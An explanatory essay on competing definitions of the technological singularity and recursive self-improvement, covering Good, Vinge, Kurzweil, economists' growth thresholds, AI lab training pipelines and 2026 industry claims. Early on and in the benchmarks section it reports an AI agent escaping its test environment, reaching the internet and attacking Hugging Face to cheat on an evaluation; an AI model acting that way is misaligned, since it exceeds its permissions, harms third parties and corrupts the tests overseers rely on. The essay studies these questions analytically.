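# The AI singularity as recursive self-improvement, and its relation to automated machine learning

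## Meanings of the singularity, and how an AI system is built

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines drive technical change, especially in the machines themselves, faster than people can follow or control. For most of the idea's history, it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. One version rests on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly improve the systems that do the improving. Engineers have long had a narrower kind of software for designing machines, called automated machine learning (AutoML), which chooses the algorithm, settings or structure of a machine-learning model in place of a human engineer. Whether AutoML counts as a step towards the singularity depends a good deal on what "singularity" means, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies used the word in ways that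 are hard to reconcile.

### The claims of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in late July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote much the same on X in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Those advances included an alarming incident in which an agent (an AI program that carries out a task over many steps) running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that it could cheat on an evaluation.

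Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, when he closed Google's developer conference by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti reported in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026) that he and his colleagues had debated the wording beforehand. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing its text in *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

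Altman's own position has shifted. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A year later he said humanity was in the singularity. Then in December 2026 he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This reversal would be odd if the singularity had an agreed marker, but Sanders notes that it has none.

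Some of the disagreement is about facts. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the industry had not yet achieved full RSI, which it described as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The economist John Quiggin disagreed with Altman more strongly. The subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power".

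But much of the disagreement is about what the word means. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, writes that the industry sees the singularity as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about the Hugging Face breach, used a stricter definition, in which people lose control of the AI, and the AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The breach did not meet that definition, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson and Altman could therefore disagree about the singularity even if they agreed on every detail of the breach.

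### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because such a machine would also be better at designing machines, Good inferred that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this passage and Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. An advantage of the definition is that it is specific enough for us to tell that nobody built one in that time.

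Good's definition is hard to apply because of the word "all". In the summer of 2026, Musk argued that AI is "already superhuman at many things", as quoted by Axios, but an AI can be that capable and still not meet the definition. A tester would need a list of intellectual activities and the best human performer at each, and the machine would fail if a person still beat it at any one of them. Even a machine that passed would only be the trigger for the explosion Good described. To show the explosion itself, an observer would also have to see a series of successors, each built by the previous machine and better than it.

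Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, established "the Singularity" as a term. His 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, defines it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge listed four ways to get there: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large computer network that "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence, an interface so intimate that its human user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is an AI in the ordinary sense. Decades earlier, John von Neumann had spoken of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought he meant normal progress. In Vinge's view, progress without superhuman intelligence would produce a glut of technical riches but not a singularity.

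Vinge described signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas that once took decades to become commonplace would do so in months. If the singularity was not going to happen, he said, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

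The event itself is much harder to identify. Vinge expected the trigger to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". His criterion also depends partly on the forecasters, since it is met when their models stop working. Forecasting models often fail for ordinary reasons, and it may take years to tell whether a forecast was bad or the world had become unpredictable. Two historians could therefore agree on everything that happened and still date Vinge's singularity a decade apart.

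In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues from growth curves that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up, with the overall rate doubling about every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would hold some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting the first decade at twice the starting rate gives 20 years of progress, and the second at four times gives 40. Continuing to the tenth decade, at 1,024 times, brings the total to 20,460. This method overstates the total because it counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, but a stricter sum gives the same order of magnitude.

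Kurzweil describes the singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Some of the change he tracked is measurable. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. But the curve doesn't show when the rupture occurs. He calls it the "nearly vertical phase" of the growth, and where a smooth curve starts to look vertical depends on how the axes are drawn. In the later essay *Reinventing humanity*, he calls the singularity "a future period", which gives it a duration but still doesn't establish when it begins. His dated forecasts are easier to test. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

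### Growth to infinity, and growth past a threshold

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. For example, 1/y has a singularity at y = 0. Fast growth alone does not produce one. If a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially, which means it doubles at fixed intervals and always remains finite. If it grows in proportion to its square, dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. These times add up to twenty years, so according to the formula x becomes infinite in year twenty.

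Economists use the word for both milder and stricter versions of this. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the competing definitions by date, including a distinction that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew in 2019. In their "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any given time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's singularity fits Type I, since he says that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In 2020, David Roodman fitted a Type II equation to the long history of world output and remarked that the real economy "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". The strict mathematical definition makes a poor test because nobody can ever observe infinite output. At most, data can show doubling times shrinking as the equation predicts until a physical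 limit intervenes.

Robin Hanson gave the word an economic meaning with no infinity in it. His article of 2008, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", with very rapid change afterwards, and counts at least two in the past. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering. Farmers doubled their numbers about every 900 years. With industry, world output came to double about every 15 years. Each switch multiplied the growth rate by somewhere between 60 and 250. Another of the same kind, the article says, would have the world economy doubling every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so that forecast is rather faster than its own multipliers imply.)

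Hanson reads the recent record differently from Kurzweil. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, world growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, and no single technology visibly affected it. Hanson's version of the singularity also doesn't require machines that design better machines. Because human labour earns most of the income in rich countries, computers that merely matched people at most mental work would be enough, provided factories could make them as fast as customers wanted them. Hanson thought the most likely route was copying human brains into software. This singularity would be very easy to observe, since even at the slow end, with a doubling every three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year.

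The economist William Nordhaus set a lower and more precise threshold. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year, and the 2021 version keeps that figure. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has put growth of 20 to 30 percent at roughly ten times the current world rate. An economy growing at 20 percent doubles in a little under four years, so it could meet Nordhaus's definition for decades without coming near Hanson's doubling times of weeks or months. The exact figure is a convention (Cunningham's list includes authors who put the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent), but anyone with the national accounts can check whether growth has crossed it.

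Nordhaus also asked what signs should appear before a singularity. In his model, the economy runs on labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, information capital takes over a growing share of production, and because the economy produces that capital, growth keeps speeding up. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers end up hardly mattering. With an elasticity of 1.25, technology improving by 10 percent a year and a constant labour force, growth in his simulation exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

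From the model he drew six tests and ran them on American data:

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative: the peak was in the 1950s, and 2000–2014 averaged 1.0 percent a year |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
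| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but slow |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the information industries | Negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated from the two positive results and estimated that the singularity was about a century or more away. That estimate is out of date because his data end around 2015, before the language models that prompted the claims of 2026. The tests still apply, and he intended them to be something others could keep updating.

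The 20 percent threshold can produce both false positives and false negatives. A country rebuilding after a war, or a small one that discovers oil, may cross it for a year without any help from AI. The more awkward problem is that AI could change a great deal before output changed at all. Axios pointed out that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to reach daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to learn. Sanders reports that Altman expects AI to lower prices so much that "GDP may go down" while people live much better. Statisticians correct output for falling prices, but imperfectly for new goods, which is why Nordhaus included the sixth test. If Altman is right about prices and the correction fails, the 20 percent threshold would miss the singularity, even though it is the most measurable definition available.

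### Which definitions conflict

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Yudkowsky associates the Accelerating Change school with Kurzweil, the Event Horizon school with Vinge, and the Intelligence Explosion school with Good and himself. The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to predict when particular technologies will arrive. The core claim of Event Horizon is that minds better than ours will make the future qualitatively stranger. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable,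 because only a mind at least as smart could know what a smarter mind would do. The core claim of Intelligence Explosion is that intelligence improves the means of improving intelligence, which creates a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, so the ascent to superintelligence is abrupt.

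The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Extending the present trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that nobody can predict anything past that arrival. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress will by then have far outpaced the old trend. Kurzweil explicitly rejects Vinge's horizon and holds that people can make "meaningful statements" about life after it. The strong claims of Vinge's and Good's schools also conflict, though less obviously, because predicting a rapid climb to superintelligence means predicting what minds smarter than ours will do.

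The economists' definitions don't fit into the three schools. Hanson trusts historical patterns, as Kurzweil does, but his pattern is a few sudden steps with steady growth in between. Nordhaus's growth-rate threshold is compatible with any of the schools, or with none of them. Yudkowsky disliked definitions that came without premises and conclusions, and the threshold would be one of those if Nordhaus had not based it on a model. Still, a threshold that doesn't specify a cause is useful because people who disagree about the mechanism can all check the same number.

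Whether the 2026 claims that "we are in the singularity" are true therefore depends on which meaning is intended. They are easiest to defend in the sense of Accelerating Change, which does not specify a point at which the singularity begins. In the sense of Good's intelligence explosion, they are claims about who or what designs the next AI system. These claims can be investigated, but only by someone who knows what designing an AI system involves.

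### How a laboratory builds a model

An AI model is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that stand for text, images or other data, and outputs numbers that software turns into a word, a label or an action. Nearly all leading models are neural networks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes these as collections of simple, uniform, connected units, often thousands to billions of them. The units and connections have adjustable numbers called parameters. The network's architecture is the kinds of unit it has, how many layers they form, and how they are connected. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their parameters differ.

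The parameters are set by training rather than by hand. A program shows the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The usual method is called gradient descent. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter w, which starts at 1, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. The model gives 2, which is 4 too low, for a squared error of 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is −16, so w should rise, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the model now gives 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Repeating this process moves w toward 3, the correct value. With a learning rate of 0.3, w would instead jump to 5.8, the squared error would grow to about 31, and every further step would increase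 it.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person or program chooses before training starts, unlike the parameters, which are found during training. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers and the number of examples the program processes before each adjustment to the parameters. There is no formula for the best values, so people find them through experience and trial and error, and each trial requires training a model.

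Experiments therefore require a lot of compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training, running or experimenting with AI systems. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2016, which performed 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second by Nordhaus's figure, would have needed two years at full speed to do this.

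Researchers compare a new model with the old one using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might contain a thousand programming problems, each with automatic checks that the submitted program passes or fails. A high score can be misleading if the answers leaked into the model's training data or if the model found a way to cheat, as the agent that attacked Hugging Face was trying to do.

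Laboratories differ in detail, but the making of a new language model goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers decide what the next model should do better, and they collect and filter data for it.
2. They try changes to the architecture, the data and the hyperparameters on small models, where a failure is cheap, and estimate which of the changes will still help at full size.
3. In pre-training, they train the full-size network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. This is a single long run, and a costly one to get wrong.
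4. In mid-training, they continue on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, for instance computer code.
5. In post-training, they turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant or agent. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.
6. They run benchmarks and safety tests, go back to an earlier step if the results are poor, and release the model if they are good enough.

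These stages overlap. According to The Innermost Loop newsletter *Welcome to May 17, 2026* (2026), which relayed Musk's account, the half-trillion-parameter Grok 4.3 model was still improving every few days after its release. A successor three times the size had finished pre-training and was about to start mid-training, with release three or four weeks away.

Such small updates have limits. Erden stresses that a neural network trained further on new material alone tends to overwrite what it knew before, and that the standard remedy, mixing the old examples back in, takes more and more computation as they accumulate. Erden's claim that current methods are "completely incapable" of learning continually is too strong if Grok's updates were as Musk described them. But for a large gain in ability, laboratories have generally gone back to the first step and trained another model. When the existing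 model does some or all of the work in those six steps, the new one is its successor in the sense relevant to recursive self-improvement.

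## Defining the singularity as machines that design their successors

The singularity can be defined using only the engineering claim in Good's idea, as the point at which AI systems design their own successors. This definition applies whatever those successors do to the economy or to anyone's ability to forecast. It is appealing because an outsider could check whether it had been met, without judging where Kurzweil's curve starts to look vertical or waiting for the national accounts. A laboratory has records of who wrote the training code, chose the data and decided which experiments to run, so an auditor with access to them could determine whether people or machines had designed a given model.

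Some writers already treat the singularity and machine-made successors as one subject. The EA Forum's entry *Intelligence explosion* gives "singularity" as another name for an AI rapidly reaching superhuman ability through recursive self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the singularity, the hypothesised end state, from the intelligence explosion, the process that leads there, and from recursive self-improvement, the mechanism that drives the process. Defining the singularity as machines that design their successors applies the name to the mechanism instead of the end state. The mechanism is the easiest of the three to observe, but it guarantees the least about what follows.

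The definition names an event, so people can forecast when it will happen. In May 2026, Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455* put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He meant an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". That phrase describes an ability, and a company might have such a system without ever letting it try. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same forecast as one about a model "fully training its successor", which is an event. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicitly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep the humans employed anyway. An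 auditor looking only for the event could therefore miss that a company has long had the ability.

### Rival definitions of recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement has a longer history than the forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term, and perhaps coining it, in writings from 2001 onwards. He tied it to a seed AI, "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In his account, the benefits begin only once the system has some intelligence to apply to improving itself, and true recursion comes later, after it has reached general intelligence.

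In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) set a stricter condition, that an RSI system must not only improve but also get "better at getting better". At the lowest of his three levels, software modifies itself without improving, like a computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection. In ordinary self-improvement, a program tunes itself against some score, but its basic algorithm stays the same and the gains soon shrink. Only recursive self-improvement can repeatedly replace the whole approach with a different one, with each version better than the original at producing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. Zhang and colleagues apply his levels to the language models of 2026 and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest.

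Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves the term RSI for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." This definition requires autonomy but not speed, so a system that spent ten years alone producing one slightly better model would qualify. A month earlier, Axios had used RSI for AI merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research. By that definition, Anthropic was already doing RSI.

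Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, describes two versions of recursive self-improvement: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get "a compounding speedup" in productivity. He thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic, although he calls the evidence suggestive and not conclusive. He also says that AI systems have not yet shown the creativity behind ideas that change the whole field.

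Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, asks for more than either. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he sets three conditions for RSI: the loop is closed, so models keep producing models; it amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and it keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, because thousands of similar agents will tend to try similar things, a few people will still have to direct them, and executives will still fight over compute. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

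In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham read Lambert as requiring faster-than-exponential growth. His own wording is a little looser, since it also fits steady exponential growth, where each step is bigger than the last in absolute terms. They place Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the other extreme, for having used "RSI" to mean any feedback from AI to better AI.

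Cunningham and colleagues decided not to use RSI as a technical term because its meanings vary so widely. They write that the loosest sense would cover "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". They also object that the stricter senses encourage an inference, as old as Good's article, that full automation guarantees acceleration. Improvements may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, or the loop may run short of data or compute. The economists therefore study whether an acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without growth in human labour or other outside inputs.

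### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, distinguishes at least three thresholds that "fully autonomous" could refer to. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she imagines removing every human from a sector and asks how far output would fall. Farm output would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors would sit idle. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss would first be less than 100 percent, meaning that the machines can produce something by themselves, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing all the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now adds expense to a computer player without any benefit.

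The two losses she compares do not have to add up to 100 percent. Giving up all farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent, and giving up all farmers would cut them by 100 percent, because farmers and machinery depend on each other. For the same reason, knowing how much AI speeds up a laboratory is little help in judging whether the AI could run the laboratory alone.

Anthropic's definition of RSI, read literally, requires little more than adequacy. Under Cotra's earlier and much stricter definition of full automation, the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She concedes that the figure is arbitrary and places it somewhat past parity. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she says, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. In April 2026 she thought AI research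 had probably not reached adequacy, and that agents working without humans would get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

Cotra also doubts that anyone will notice adequacy when it arrives, because no company would hand its research over to AI as soon as the AI could barely cope. This is a problem for a definition whose main attraction was that it could be checked, since the weakest form of the event might pass without anyone running the experiment that would reveal it. Her list has six milestones because she also applies all three levels to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. An AI that had reached supremacy in research could still depend entirely on people for its hardware.

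### Five questions about a loop

The rival definitions differ mostly in which facts about a loop they care about. Five questions bring those facts out.

1. **Who does the design work?** Design includes choosing the goal, proposing changes, testing them and deciding which to keep. People may hold on to one of these jobs after giving up the others.
2. **What does the work change?** It may change a few settings, the code around a model, the model's weights (another word for its parameters) or the way the research itself is done. Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving language-model systems in a similar way, by whether they alter the prompt, a stored memory or set of skills, the weights, or the surrounding code.
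3. **Does the product become the next designer?** Yudkowsky has a name for the case where it doesn't. In "non-recursive optimization", as Yampolskiy reports the idea, one component does the optimising and a different one gets optimised.
4. **Does the gain survive when compute and human labour stay fixed?** Almost any system does better with more memory or a faster processor. Yampolskiy does not count this, because the system has become no better at improving itself. It would have to invent a faster kind of memory, not buy more of the kind it has.
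5. **Do gains persist over rounds?** The philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, superintelligence follows after enough generations. His argument assumes that the capacity to design AI rises in proportion to intelligence. Without that assumption the gains may dwindle, and gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 will never add up to more than 20.

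Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind combines the last three questions into one criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Under this criterion, a system shows "positive recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work than the system did to achieve a similar advance, or gets further with the same work and information. RSI requires such gains through successive generations, while the evaluator (the test that scores the systems), the boundary of the system and the rule for counting work stay the same.

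An invented example shows how this differs from fast progress. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to find a certain improvement, and its company spends 10 units a day, so the search takes ten days. Its successor needs 130 units to find the next comparable improvement, but the company has bought more chips and now spends 26 units a day, so the search takes five days. Progress has doubled in speed, yet by Sunehag's criterion there is no recursive gain, because the second improvement took more compute than the first. The successor may still have helped. If the old model would have needed 200 units for the second improvement, the products of earlier work have made a harder task feasible, a pattern Sunehag calls "cumulative deepening". A company could continue this way for years, and its progress would look much like recursion from outside.

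Set against the questions, the definitions turn out to demand quite different things:

| Definition of RSI | Who designs | Product becomes the next designer | Gain with inputs fixed | Gains over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI contributes something | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Clark's prosaic version | People with AI help | Implied | No requirement | Yes, compounding |
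| Anthropic | AI alone | One successor is enough | No requirement | No requirement |
| Lambert | The models | Yes | Not specified | Yes, and growing |
| Yampolskiy | The system itself, or people and AI together in an "indirect" form | Yes | Yes | Yes, and growing |
| Sunehag | Each system helps to make the next | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's definition is the strictest about human involvement and among the least strict about everything else. Sunehag's is nearly the opposite, since it allows any amount of human help as long as the observer counts that help the same way each time.

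### A compiler, Engelbart's team and an AI laboratory

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. A good one makes the translated program fast. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own code, and programmers have long used each version of a compiler to build the next.

Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs, and translate its code with the old compiler. The result, A, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler translated it. The programmers then use A to translate the same code and get B, which does the same job as A in less time. If they use B to translate the code, they get B again, because A and B follow the same rules and so produce the same output from the same input. The compiler therefore gets no faster after B. Yampolskiy describes a related program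 that repeatedly optimises its own code. He supposes it might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The first two passes together would gain about 24 percent.

The compiler's output becomes the next compiler, and the gain needs no extra hardware or labour. But compiling itself changes only how fast the compiler runs. It doesn't change the rules by which the compiler improves other programs, and programmers have to supply any new ones. The compiler is therefore not recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, even though its loop is closed and consists entirely of software.

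In blog posts from 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued over a harder case. Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second, and that tools can aid each other in a circle. He imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep a set of such tools to itself and use each to improve the others until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

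The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart led a skilled team in this work for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions for a runaway were about as good as they could be. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson observed that their tools did not seem to have made them radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

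Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, anyone should expect a small team of AI minds, or a single one, to improve itself and take over the world.

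Yudkowsky answered by appealing to "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. He thought that recursivity, together with the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

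Much of this dispute is about whether the product becomes the next designer. A mouse helps a designer but does not become one, and Engelbart's engineers had the same brains at the end of the project as at the start. Yampolskiy makes the same point about computer scientists who use ever better software to write AI. As long as the scientists themselves remain unenhanced, he says, "we can't really talk about self-improvement", only about an indirect form of it. If unimproved brains held Engelbart back, an AI that redesigned AI would not necessarily stall as his team did. But if Hanson's explanation is right, an AI designer might also have to wait for thousands of small insights from other people's use of its products. Engelbart's project can't show which explanation is right, because it is a single case, the money ran out, and both explanations predict that the team would stall.

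Researchers in modern AI laboratories have started to hand part of the work of designing the next models to existing ones, a loop described in another post on Planned Obsolescence. According to Anthropic's account of its practice in mid-2026, Claude wrote most of the company's code and could carry out a well-specified experiment, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. The changes also go deeper than in the other two cases. They affect the training code and data, and through them the next model's weights, as well as the research process, as staff reorganise their days around agents. When the new model is ready, it takes over the old one's share of the design work.

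It is much harder to tell whether the gain would survive with compute and labour fixed, because a growing laboratory never holds them fixed. Some of its new inputs don't appear in its accounts. Sunehag notes that developers and their coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, and that laboratories train models on selected code from such repositories. He also cites a report by Scale AI, which supplies training data, that nearly half of its new model-training projects in early 2026 involved practice environments for reinforcement learning. A better model may result from this outside work as well as from its predecessor's contribution.

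A cleaner test would give successive models the same improvement task and the same compute, and compare their results. Anthropic does this on a small scale by asking each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. This shows whether models are getting better at one narrow step of the design work, but people chose the task and how to score it. To show that gains persist through the whole loop, a laboratory would need to test several generations of full-size models with the same evaluator throughout.

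### Unpredictability and social change

Readers who learned the word "singularity" from Vinge may feel that this definition leaves out the point. It doesn't require a horizon beyond which forecasts fail or any change in how people live, so a laboratory could build a machine that meets it without anyone outside noticing. It covers only the starting mechanism of the Intelligence Explosion, one of Yudkowsky's three schools.

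Its defenders can reply that superintelligence, unpredictability and social change are better treated as possible consequences, because people can then argue about whether they follow instead of when to use the word "singularity". Clark expects automated AI research to lead into "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", which is close to Vinge's view, but he offers this as a prediction about what comes after the event. Anthropic's essay argues that achieving recursive improvement would not by itself suggest an immediate change in industry, markets or the organisation of society. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Reed (2026) questions an even earlier step in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

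The reply is methodologically sound, but it does less to justify the name "singularity". Most people who hear that the singularity has happened will expect something much larger than a model designed by a machine. A company that announced the singularity because a machine had designed one successor would be correct under this definition, but it would badly mislead the public.

### What the "self" refers to

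Another difficulty is the "self" in self-improvement. Yampolskiy noted that a few rounds of RSI might replace most of the original program's code, and asked what would then be left of the self that was improving. To avoid this puzzle, he suggested reading the initials as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", meaning that the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

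In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is in a laboratory where the improver consists of many copies of one model, working towards automatic scores that someone designed to stand in for human judgement. The self could be the model alone, the model with its tools and stored notes, or the entire company. If it is the company, any firm that uses its own products to develop better ones is improving itself, and so are Hanson's toolmakers. If it is only the model's weights, nearly everything that happens in the laboratory counts as outside help.

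Zhang and colleagues take a strict view of self-improvement, based on von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. A photocopied sheet of paper does not reproduce itself, because the copier is not part of the paper. They argue that full autonomous self-improvement requires a system to obtain an adequate description of its own workings and to simulate and change them. In their assessment, present language models can do this only partially.

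Sunehag is more permissive, and lets an observer draw the boundary in various places if it stays fixed for the whole comparison. A prompt written by the program that runs the model counts as outside information if the boundary encloses only the model, but writing it is part of the system's own work if the boundary encloses the program too. If a company counts its engineers' debugging in one generation but not in the next, its system will seem to have become more efficient.

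Defining the singularity in terms of successors also removes some of the problem, because no single thing has to persist through all the changes. It matters only who or what built the next system. An AI might well build it by working from the laboratory's documents, code and experimental results, without access to its own weights. Designing a successor looks easier for a program than rewriting itself completely, though Zhang and colleagues may be right about what such a rewrite requires.

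### How strict the definition should be

A remaining objection is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Blacksmiths made better tools with the tools they had, and engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. If every contribution one generation of technology makes to the next counts, the singularity has always been under way, which is why Cunningham and colleagues wanted a narrower concept.

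Requiring AI to do all of the work can be too strict a standard. A company that automates 99 percent of its research but keeps one person to approve each training run might progress many times faster without ever having a model that AI had designed alone. The company would still meet Cotra's parity standard, since losing the AIs would hurt it more than losing the people. Parity is the better test of when AI has become the main source of progress, though full autonomy is more useful for judging whether humans remain in control.

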